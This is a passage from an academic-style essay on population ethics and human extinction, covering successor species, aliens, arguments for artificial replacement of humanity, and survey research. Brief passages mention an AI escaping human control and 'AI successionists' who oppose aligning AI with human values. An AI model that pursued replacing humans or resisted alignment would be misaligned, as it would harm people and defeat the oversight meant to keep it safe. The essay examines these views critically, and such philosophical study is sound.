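The earlier agent therefore creates a miserable person to influence the later one. Both agents would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three people at 5. With an unrestricted average, they would have got that outcome, because the later agent would also have counted the person at 0.

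The restriction may not even remove the background. Most of our choices hardly affect how many wild animals will live at each level of welfare over the next hundred years, even if they affect *which* animals will live. So we can still treat at least a trillion mammals as background. This reply works well for ordinary choices, but less well for human extinction, which could change the lives of a great many wild animals.

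### When we don't know who else exists

So far we have assumed that we know how large the background population is. If we don't, it matters again that our effect on the average shrinks as that population grows. The usual way to deal with uncertainty is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. On the average view, we can make a much larger difference if there are few other beings, so the possibility of a small background population can dominate the calculation even if it is unlikely.

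*Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* gives an extreme example of this. Ava thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that she is the only real being, and that otherwise there are 10<sup>18</sup> beings. She can either gain one unit of welfare herself or give a thousand units to each of a thousand others. If the others are real, helping them raises the average by 10<sup>−12</sup>. If she is alone, helping herself raises it by 1, which is an expected gain of 10<sup>−9</sup> given the one-in-a-billion chance. On the average view, she should therefore help herself, even though she is almost certain that helping the others would do a million times more good.

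The same reasoning applies if we don't know whether there are aliens. Suppose the background contains 10<sup>20</sup> animals with an average welfare of zero, and there is an even chance that it also contains 10<sup>30</sup> aliens with a welfare of 10. Adding 10<sup>17</sup> future people with a welfare of 2 would raise the average by about 0.002 if there are no aliens, and lower it by less than a trillionth if there are. On the average view, we should therefore try to survive, even if we were 99% sure that the aliens exist.

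This keeps the mere possibility of flourishing aliens from counting against humanity's survival, but for a bad reason. The aliens drop out of the calculation because there would be so many of them, not because they are irrelevant to whether our lives are worth adding. Defenders of averaging could handle uncertainty differently, for example by dividing the expected total welfare by the expected number of beings. This solves Ava's problem, but it can favor an option that is certain to lead to a lower average.

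## Whether successors could take humanity's place

Ancient Egyptians and unreachable aliens are part of the background population, which exists whether or not humanity survives. Other beings might exist only if humanity died out. Another animal might evolve high intelligence, aliens might settle the part of space we would have used, or machines we had built might carry on without us. If these successors had good lives, they would make up for some of what extinction destroyed.

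Aliens could partly replace humanity. Suppose their future will have a value of 500 if humanity survives, and 580 if humanity dies out and leaves them more room. The 500 is background value, present in both outcomes, so only the extra 80 offsets the loss of humanity.

### The arithmetic of replacement

On views that count value wherever it occurs, such as the total view, the expected loss from extinction is *V* − *p* × *S*, where *V* is the value of humanity's future, *p* is the chance that a successor would replace us, and *S* is the value of the successor's future.

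| Value of our future | Chance of a successor | Value of its future | Expected loss from extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | – | 100 |
| 100 | 30% | 80 | 76 |
| 100 | 90% | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 50% | −60 | 130 |
| 100 | 90% | 200 | −80 (a gain) |

Our future is worth 100 in every row, even where our extinction would be a loss of only 10. If a good teacher leaves a school and an equally good one starts the next day, the pupils lose very little, but the first teacher's lessons still had value. In the same way, a likely successor makes our extinction less of a loss without making human lives any less valuable.

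The formula also treats the people alive at the end like everyone else. If a war killed 8 billion people, the total view would count their lost years as part of the 100, and a successor's happiness could make up for those years. A contractualist such as Finneron-Burns would disagree, because the victims could object to being killed no matter how well another species later fared.

### Another species on Earth

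Tonn (2007), in *Futures Sustainability*, uses a similar calculation to argue that life on Earth has its best chance with humans. He compares the chance that humans will avoid extinction with the chance that a new intelligent species would evolve after us and then avoid extinction itself. Suppose humans have a 50% chance. If a new species has a 30% chance of evolving and then a 50% chance of lasting, its overall chance is only 15%.

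Tonn's rule would favour extinction if humans had only a 10% chance of lasting, because the chance that another intelligent species would evolve and last if we died out now is 15%. But the rule seems to overlook that another species could still evolve if humanity carries on and fails later, provided there is enough time and we haven't ruined the planet. The chance that *some* intelligent species lasts would then be 10% plus 15% of the remaining 90%, or 23.5%, compared with 15% if we died out now. Pessimism about our own prospects is therefore not enough reason to make way for another species.

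If plants have another 1.8 billion years, a successor species that took fifty million years to evolve would miss less than 3% of that time, so the delay would matter fairly little. The chance that a successor would evolve at all is much harder to estimate, and it depends on how humanity ends. If the improbable steps towards intelligence were early ones, such as the origin of complex cells, evolution would have to repeat them after a disaster that left only bacteria, but not after a pandemic that killed only humans.

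### Aliens who would fill the space

*Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?* argues that discovering aliens nearby would mean the galaxy probably contains billions of civilisations, one of which would "fill the vacuum" if we died out. Our expansion would then be mostly zero-sum, since we would be taking places that others could have had. On this argument, the usual case for preventing extinction assumes that the universe would be morally empty without us.

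That is a fair criticism of anyone who calculates the value of settling the stars and forgets that others might do so. But we haven't discovered any aliens, and distant civilisations that never reach our part of space would leave it empty. The economist Robin Hanson does expect aliens to take all of space eventually. In *What Is At Stake?* he says that once we meet them, what matters is the difference we make to the mix. He concludes that we can "relax a bit", because only part of the universe's future value depends on us, though he thinks that part is still astronomical.

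*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* covers the case in which other civilisations are certain to use the resources we leave behind. The chance of a replacement would then be 100%, so the loss from our extinction would be *V* − *S*. Human survival would add value only if our descendants would do more good with those resources than the aliens would.

Nobody has any evidence on whether successors could take humanity's place, but people have made guesses. *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* gives one author's guess that humans with the help of superintelligent AI would almost certainly create a "strong utopia". It gives aliens with the same help about a 1% chance of doing so, a 43% chance of a future that is merely "pretty good" and a 5% chance of a mild dystopia. It also predicts that an AI that had escaped human control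 would almost certainly produce a future of little value, probably with nobody conscious in it.

These odds favor humans over aliens by a margin that may reflect bias toward humans. Still, *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* also suggests that animals, aliens or uncontrolled AI might settle space with worse results than our descendants would. If so, a possible successor could be a reason to work harder to prevent human extinction, as in the row of the table where the loss is 130.

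### Whether a new species would console us

Someone who wants humanity to continue may not be satisfied by an equally good replacement. In a note to his lectures, Scheffler imagines that human beings are about to disappear but that a new species of nonhuman persons will suddenly emerge on Earth. If knowing this would restore our confidence in the value of our activities, perhaps we care about the survival of persons, human or not. If it wouldn't, perhaps we care about human beings in particular. Or perhaps we care about people who share our values and will keep up our traditions. In that case, even human successors would need to share our values, and nonhumans who did might serve just as well.

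Scheffler thinks that most of us hope future people will share our values, but that we also want human beings to survive even though we know their cultures will change in ways we can't predict and might not like. The new species could be "some consolation", depending on what it was like and how its history related to ours, but he doubts that it would seem just as good.

Part of Scheffler's reason is that people want what he calls a *personalized* relation to the future. Someone who expects friends, children or a community to outlive her can imagine still having a place among them. The future then seems like "a party one had to leave early" instead of a gathering of strangers. He doubts that we would feel this way about a species that had just appeared.

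Whether successors could take humanity's place in a particular activity seems to depend on what they could use. A cancer researcher would have no reason to carry on for their sake unless they got the same cancers. A physicist might be glad to leave them her results. Someone who keeps up a folk-singing tradition would want to know whether they liked to sing.

Artificial successors might do better in this respect than a species that appeared from nowhere, because we could bring them up. Danaher argues in *Science and Engineering Ethics* that creating "artificial offspring" could make our lives more meaningful. He accepts that a collective afterlife is probably an important source of meaning, and thinks such beings are a plausible and potentially better way to provide one. If he is right, people could have a personal relation to a future without humans, much as parents do to a future without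 themselves. This addresses Scheffler's worry about strangers, but not his thought that the survival of human beings matters to us in its own right.

Scheffler's doubts are about whether the new species would console us, so they don't show that a world with that species would be worse from an impartial standpoint. Someone could take no comfort in the new species and still accept that its members' lives were as good as ours.

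### What "humanity" means

Whether a successor would replace humanity or continue it depends on what we mean by humanity. Frick raises this question at the end of his article on humanity's survival. He imagines human beings continuing to exist, but in separate generations that each start from scratch and don't know that anyone came before them. The species survives, he says, but much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost.

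In *‘Humanity’*, published in 2024, Finneron-Burns describes three more cases in which *Homo sapiens* survives but many people would say that humanity had ended:

- **Last Man Standing.** A catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but can't rebuild the population.
- **The Stupid Virus.** A virus removes everyone's ability to reason, so there is no more art, science or complex language.
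- **Hell on Earth.** Everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government.

If humanity is over in these cases, it must be more than a collection of human bodies. One could define it by what humans can do. Finneron-Burns quotes Bostrom's definition of humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Toby Ord's remark that he means the word to cover any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. But then humanity could continue without any humans. We might copy our minds into computers that preserved our memories and values, or build conscious machines that made discoveries and enjoyed their lives. On Bostrom's definition, a world containing only the descendants of these copied minds or machines would still contain humanity.

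Two people can agree that we must prevent human extinction even if one hopes that *Homo sapiens* lasts as long as possible and the other is happy for something more capable to take its place.

Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies *with* reason, culture and flourishing. By this definition, humanity ends in all three of her cases, and also if machines replace us. To explain why the bodies matter, she draws on Williams to argue that it matters to us whether humans or robots have these abilities, because of the kinship we feel with our own kind, though it may make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos.

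Her definition fits the machines better than it fits Hell on Earth. If a cruel world government fell after a century and people's lives became good again, we would naturally say that humanity had survived it, not that humanity had died out and come back. The tyranny seems to have removed the point of humanity's survival, and Frick might describe the case that way too.

She also claims more than her argument supports when she writes that it is "no better" for intelligent life to continue without humans than to go extinct. Kinship may explain why we would mourn humanity even if happy machines took over, but not why a planet full of friendship, music and discovery would be no better than a barren one. If aliens could destroy such machines, it would surely be better if they left them alone.

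### The case for stepping aside

Some philosophers think that we should make way for artificial successors. Dietrich, in *After The Humans Are Gone*, argues that people and other living things would benefit most if we built intelligent machines and then caused our own extinction. The New Atlantis essay *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec's prediction of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

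Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, gives a more careful argument:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including being conscious.
2. We can design them without many human failings, such as cruelty, unfulfillable desires and bodies that deteriorate with age.
3. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make future lives much better, we should make it, even if this changes who will exist.
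4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and they would support better lives if we used them for artificial beings instead of humans.
5. Once all this is possible, we should therefore let our species die out and leave the world's resources to them.

Shiller thinks that stepping aside would be "the good and decent thing", but he doesn't say that refusing would be wrong or that anyone should be prevented from having children. Nor does he want anyone to be forced into it or to kill themselves. Humans could have fewer children in each generation, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company.

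Shiller defends the third step by comparing it with the common belief that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by ruining the climate for future generations. The objection must be that we would be choosing a future with worse lives over one with better lives, because the non-identity problem prevents us from saying that particular future people would be worse off than they would have been. But then it is hard to see why we shouldn't make a comparable sacrifice to get a future with much better lives than people would otherwise have. He adds that most policies do both good and harm in the distant future, so we could hardly do anything if only the harm counted.

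The asymmetry offers only limited protection from this argument. Even Frick thinks if we will create one of two possible people, we should choose the one whose life would go better. If the next generation will consist either of humans or of machines with better lives, this seems to favour the machines. Frick would have to rely on humanity's final value to explain why we should prefer humans.

### Where the argument can fail

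Shiller replies to the objection that imperfection makes our lives deeper by arguing that we could give artificial beings whatever imperfections improved a life, including gambling problems or a neurotic search for romantic love. He adds that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount of misery. Some people would rather improve human beings than replace them, but Shiller thinks it is probably easier to start afresh than to repair bodies and minds that evolved for survival, not happiness. He also points out that even perfected humans would need food and space that machines might not.

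He thinks it is very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether artificial minds existed. This is a more serious problem for his proposal than he suggests. Suppose the machines' future would be worth 200 if they were conscious and nothing if they weren't, while ours would be worth 100. Replacing ourselves would be better on average only if they were more than 50% likely to be conscious. Even then, it would make sense to wait if we could learn more, because a mistake would be permanent and a delay of a few centuries is a tiny part of a long future.

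Another way to resist the idea that successors could take humanity's place is to value humanity as a particular thing. Suppose its survival is worth an extra 50, which no successor could replace. In the table's row with a 90% chance of a successor worth 100, the loss from extinction rises from 10 to 60. But in the row where the successor is worth 200, extinction is still a gain of 30. Cohen's conservatism has the same limit, since a large enough improvement can still justify losing something valuable.

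Shiller regards our attachment to our species as a bias, like favouring one's own sex or race. That may be true if the attachment leads us to ignore the machines' interests once they exist. It is less obviously true before we have made them, when nobody is being treated unfairly. Wanting grandchildren more than a higher average happiness in the universe doesn't seem to resemble racism. This wish also bears on Shiller's third step, which applies only if the sacrifice we make is comparatively small. Never having human grandchildren would be a great loss to many people, even if they had machines for company.

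Shiller does allow that we could keep a small number of humans for the sake of diversity, which brings him close to Frick, who wants humanity to flourish but not to be as numerous as possible. A few million people living well alongside a much larger population of machines might satisfy Frick, but not if the people were too isolated to keep up their culture, as in Last Man Standing. So the two disagree most sharply about whether any flourishing human society should remain, and Shiller's argument gives little reason to get rid of the last one, since it would use so few resources.

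### Who gets to decide

The idea now has supporters outside philosophy. Vox's *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Vox calls supporters of this idea AI successionists. They believe AIs could become our moral superiors, and that it is wrong to suppress them or even to align them with human values.

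Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label understates how many technologists want "posthumans" to take over from our biological species. Many who reject AI successionism, Torres argues, also want this, but want the posthumans to be transformed versions of ourselves. Torres drew the same distinction in Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), which describes the investor Peter Thiel hesitating when an interviewer asked whether the human race should endure. Thiel later mentioned uploading our minds to computers.

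The difference between the two plans could be very important for people now alive. If uploading preserves a person, those who choose it would live on, whereas a separate successor would outlive them. But both plans could leave the world without biological humans, and Torres is right that someone who wants our species to survive should object to both.

Torres also thinks extinction is bad chiefly because of the suffering and early deaths it would involve. This counts strongly against a violent takeover but only weakly against Shiller's proposal, in which people freely have fewer children and nobody dies early. But that proposal works only if the machines are as kind and wise as Shiller assumes and leave the remaining humans in peace. Successionists who think it wrong to align AI with human values would give up the most obvious way to ensure this.

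## What people judge when asked about human extinction

Philosophers on every side of this debate rely on claims about what most people think. Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people than between that war and one that kills everyone. Scheffler expected most people to become discouraged in an infertile world, and defenders of the asymmetry point out that hardly anyone blames a couple for not having a happy child. These claims are partly psychological, and psychologists have tested some of them since 2019.

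### How many people think extinction would be bad

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and China whether human extinction in the next hundred years would be good, bad or neither.

| Sample | Bad | Good | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2022 (185 people) | 68.6% | 6.5% | 24.9% |
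| China, 2023 (143 people) | 69.9% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| US, 2024 (251 people) | 66.1% | 6.8% | 27.1% |

These are small online samples, so the close match between the two countries may be partly luck. The "neither" answers are also hard to interpret. The 2024 participants also rated how bad extinction would be on a scale from 1 to 7, and 73.7% chose a number above the midpoint. Only 66.1% had just called extinction bad, so some who answered "neither" or "good" must have rated it above the midpoint.

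Most participants imagined a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused a great deal of suffering. They judged a painless extinction to be less bad, but on average still bad. This counts against the idea that people object only to the suffering. It doesn't show that they care about the lost future, because even a painless catastrophe could kill eight billion people who want to live.

### Deaths or the lost future

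In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's comparison on about 2,500 people to separate how bad they find the deaths from how bad they find the loss of the future. They replaced his wars with unspecified catastrophes, one killing 80% of the world's population and the other killing everyone. They chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make it more believable that the survivors could recover.

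Participants first ranked the two catastrophes and a third outcome with no catastrophe. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% of people dying, or between 80% and everyone dying. The researchers counted those who chose the second as finding extinction *uniquely bad*. Other participants got a different version of the question.

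| Version | British sample | US sample | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 100% of people die | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| 80% or 100% of zebras die | 44% | 35% | – |
| 80% or 100% of people become sterile | 47% | 29% | – |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants will have a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

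The first row shows that Parfit was right about most people. Schubert and colleagues think this is because people feel strongly for the victims and overlook the long-term consequences. The zebra and sterilisation results support the first part of this explanation, since more people found extinction uniquely bad when no humans died. (The effect of sterilisation was not statistically significant in the US sample.) The results with the reminder support the second part.

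But some people may have had the future in mind from the start and doubted that the survivors would recover. As Alexandrie and Eden note, a war that permanently shrinks the population is nearly as bad on the total view as one that kills everyone. The basic version didn't say whether the survivors would recover, the reminder said that they could, and the version with the wonderful future guaranteed that they would. So the rise from 23% to 50% may partly reflect what people were told about recovery. The reminder may also have led people to guess which answer the researchers hoped for.

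The percentages leave out everyone who gave a different ranking. Among those given the basic version, that was 17% of the British participants and about a third of the Oxford students. Perhaps some of them thought it would be worse for a fifth of humanity to survive in a ruined world than for nobody to survive. Including everyone lowers the British figures from 23% to 19% for the basic version and from 77% to 67% for the wonderful future.

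Even so, describing the future as wonderful made a large difference to people's judgments, and in a separate US survey, people who expected a better future also judged extinction to be worse. This fits Clifton's contrast between losing a utopia and losing a dystopia. But people may not have been thinking only of happy lives, because the description also said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. That loss would matter to Frick and Knutzen whether or not it affected anyone's happiness.

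### Lost progress and long histories

Coleman and colleagues asked about this more directly by having American participants rate possible reasons why extinction would be good or bad. The most strongly endorsed reasons it would be bad were that all human progress would be lost, that we would fail in our duty to protect future generations, and that the people dying would be in pain.

The loss of progress seems close to Knutzen's concern about unfinished business. But "progress" can also mean what people have already achieved, and in that sense the answer is closer to Cohen's wish to keep the valuable things we have. The duty to future generations is harder to explain. On Frick's account of the asymmetry, extinction doesn't break any such duty, because it leaves nobody whom we have failed. Participants may have rejected this view, or they may have approved of protecting future generations without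 noticing that after extinction there would be none to protect.

*Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a conference poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports an experiment on whether people want humanity to last for reasons other than the number of happy lives. It compared a humanity of 1 million people at a time lasting 300,000 years with one of 1 billion at a time lasting 300 years. Total population and happiness were the same in both. Participants preferred the longer history.

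The total view implies that respondents should have been indifferent, and Handfield and Lenman would agree. We would expect their preference if people think, as Frick does, that humanity is worth keeping for its own sake. Respondents might also have thought that 300 years is too short to finish science, or that a world of a million people sounds more pleasant. Comparing one million years with two million would help rule out the explanation about science.

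### Whether people accept the asymmetry

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) found in *Population ethical intuitions* that people think it is good to add happy people to the world and bad to add unhappy ones. If so, most people don't share Narveson's neutrality about making happy people. The article also describes a survey by the economist Dean Spears about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% of participants thought the child's happiness and misery would both be relevant, and only 15% thought misery alone would be.

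However, when Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, close to the midpoint of 4. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, Stijn Bruers has only weak confidence that people reject neutrality and the asymmetry, because he expects their answers to depend on which other populations they could choose. Frick makes a similar claim about value itself, so he could accept this variation without regarding it as a mistake.

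Caviola and colleagues also asked what proportion of people would have to be happy for a world to be better than no world. The happy people would feel as if they were falling in love, and the unhappy ones as if they were being tortured. The average answer was about 75%. In another experiment, the average ranged from 62% when the happiness was extreme and the suffering mild to 82% when the happiness was mild and the suffering extreme.

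People seem to give suffering extra weight, though they may just think that torture is more intense than love. On average, they also think that enough happiness can make up for torture. Crisp doubts this, and he would point out that most of these people have probably never been tortured.

### Bad, but not the first priority

People can think extinction would be very bad without giving it much attention. In the first US sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when Coleman and colleagues asked another US sample to rank it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

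The participants didn't think extinction was especially unlikely. The median American put the chance at 5% this century, but said it would have to be 30% for preventing extinction to become the top priority. In China the figures were 15% and 40%. A defender of the total view who expects a long and happy future would set the threshold far lower.

The researchers tried two ways of changing people's minds. In one experiment, they first asked participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it should be the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but participants gave extinction no more priority over issues like healthcare and education. In a second experiment, a short lesson on multiplying the probability of an outcome by its value changed neither the threshold nor the priorities.

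These results suggest that people don't set their priorities by calculating how much value is at stake. They may think that people who are suffering now have a stronger claim on our help, as many philosophers who accept the asymmetry do. Or they may doubt that anyone knows how to prevent extinction, though 92% of the first US sample agreed that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly.

### Whether anyone has tested Scheffler's prediction

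Scheffler's afterlife conjecture is about what people would do and feel if they knew that humanity was about to end. According to the Jewish Chronicle's *Jewniversity Samuel Scheffler*, his evidence comes from the many audiences he has spoken to. But imagining despair is different from feeling it, and people who go to philosophy lectures are hardly typical.

The sterilisation experiment is the closest to Scheffler's infertile world. Most participants (83% in Britain and 92% in the United States) ranked universal sterility as the worst outcome and no catastrophe as the best, although sterility would not shorten anyone's life. But they judged how bad it would be, not whether they would go on with their work. Most of those who gave this ranking also saw a greater difference in badness between no sterility and 80% sterility than between 80% and 100%. Scheffler would presumably expect the step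 from 80% to 100% to be more shocking, because it ends humanity. Perhaps participants were thinking mainly of the people who would want children but be unable to have them.

An online game provides some evidence about behaviour. In *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped*, Kang, Blackburn and colleagues (2017) analysed 270 million records from a test of *ArcheAge*. Players knew that the company would delete all their data when the test ended. As that date approached, they largely stopped completing quests and developing their characters. A few players became more likely to kill others, but there was no general breakdown in behaviour.

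This resembles the doomsday scenario less than it seems, because these players were about to lose their own characters, while Scheffler asks whether people would lose heart if *others* didn't survive them. A better comparison would be a game in which players kept their characters for as long as they had planned to play, but nobody new could ever join.

Surveys of people who already expect the world to end may not be a good test of Scheffler's conjecture. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes a US survey of 1,409 people in which nearly a third said the world would end within their lifetime. Most of them presumably still go to work and make plans, which seems to count against Scheffler. But some expect God to bring about the end and may be looking forward to what comes next, while Scheffler's conjecture is mainly about people who don't believe in a personal afterlife.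 People may also say they expect the end without believing it firmly enough to change how they live.

*The Motivation to Protect Future Generations as a Source of Meaning* reports seven studies, with 3,316 participants, in which people who cared more about future generations also found more meaning in their lives. This is consistent with Scheffler's view, but it doesn't show whether they would find less meaning if there were no future generations to care about. Coleman and colleagues planned a follow-up to their poster that would come closer to Scheffler's idea, testing whether people prefer a longer history because knowing that humanity will continue makes their own lives feel more meaningful.

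No experiment seems to have tested Scheffler's conjecture itself. Timmerman points out that even if people would react as Scheffler predicts, it would still be an open question whether they *ought* to.

### Other civilisations and a certain end

No published experiment seems to have varied whether other civilisations exist or whether humanity is certain to end eventually. The Global Priorities Institute's *Psychology and Behavioral Science Research Agenda* (2024) lists how much people value "intelligent life forms that might follow humans" as a question for future research.

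People who call extinction bad may not have accepted impermanence. Schubert and colleagues cite two earlier surveys in which a slight majority didn't think humanity would ever go extinct. Many participants may therefore have been comparing extinction this century with a humanity that lasts for ever. Coleman and colleagues suggest that others may think extinction is inevitable and see little point in delaying it, but they didn't ask about this.

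Researchers could test both points by adding a sentence to the comparison between 80% and 100% dying. They could tell one group of participants that humanity will end in a billion years whatever happens. Participants who think as Craig does should then see little difference between the two catastrophes, since both lead to the same end. Researchers could tell a second group that thousands of flourishing civilisations exist too far away ever to reach us, and a third that another intelligent species will evolve on Earth if humans die out. Someone who reasons from the total view should ignore the distant civilisations but find extinction less bad if a new species would replace us. If the distant civilisations also made extinction seem less bad, people would be closer to Kahane's view that others reduce our importance.

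### When a common judgement is evidence

A view may be mistaken even if a survey shows that most people hold it. Caviola and colleagues found that participants preferred adding new suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised average happiness. Hardly any philosopher would take this as a reason to create people whose lives are worse than nothing. When the researchers prompted participants to reflect, they more strongly preferred the population with the higher total happiness.

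Reflection may also change judgements about extinction. Schubert and colleagues found that people who did better on a test of resisting tempting but wrong answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. People who had made reducing extinction risks their main cause were also more likely to find it uniquely bad. In the basic version, 86% of them did, though only 28 answered that question. Neither result settles who is right. Doing well on such a test doesn't make someone an authority on value, and people who work to prevent extinction may have chosen that work because they already agreed with Parfit.

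One of the researchers behind the 2022 experiments writes in *The psychology of population ethics* that their aim was mainly descriptive and that we should be cautious about simply accepting people's intuitive reactions. But these reactions can still be useful. *Zika, contraception and the non‐identity problem* appeals to John Rawls's idea of *reflective equilibrium*, in which we revise our theories and our judgements about cases in light of each other. If a theory conflicts with what nearly everyone thinks, that is a reason to recheck the argument for it.

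How much a survey matters therefore depends on what a philosopher has claimed. If defenders of the asymmetry rely on almost everyone finding it obvious, evidence that most people reject it weakens their case. But Parfit expected most people to disagree with him about which difference is greater, so their disagreement is no objection to his view.
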